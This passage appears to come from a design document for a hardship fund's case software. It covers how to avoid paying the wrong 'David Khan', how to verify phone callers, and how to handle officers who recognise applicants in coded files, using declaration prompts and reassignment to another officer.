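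Payment is the other weak point. If the payment tool searches for "David Khan", it may find the wrong account, and checking the name against the account won't catch the mistake because both men have the same name. The tool should therefore take the account number from the case code and never search by name. Staff who answer the phone should also ask for a date of birth and a case number, or they could tell one man about the other's debts.

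In the last case, the officer knows the applicant. The intake check catches a cousin whom the officer has declared, but not a neighbour. The officer may still recognise the neighbour from the coded file, because few families on one street have a child starting chemotherapy that week. The screen should have a button for reporting this, which closes the file and passes it to another officer without the first officer's notes. In a small town where both officers know the family, the fund could ask a neighbouring fund to review the case.

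An officer might recognise an applicant and keep quiet, or realise who it is only when the name appears on the letter. Before the letter goes out, the software should therefore ask whether the officer knows the applicant. If the answer is yes, the decision doesn't take effect, and another officer starts again from the coded file. A dishonest officer can still answer no, so the fund should investigate if a complaint or an audit later reveals a connection.
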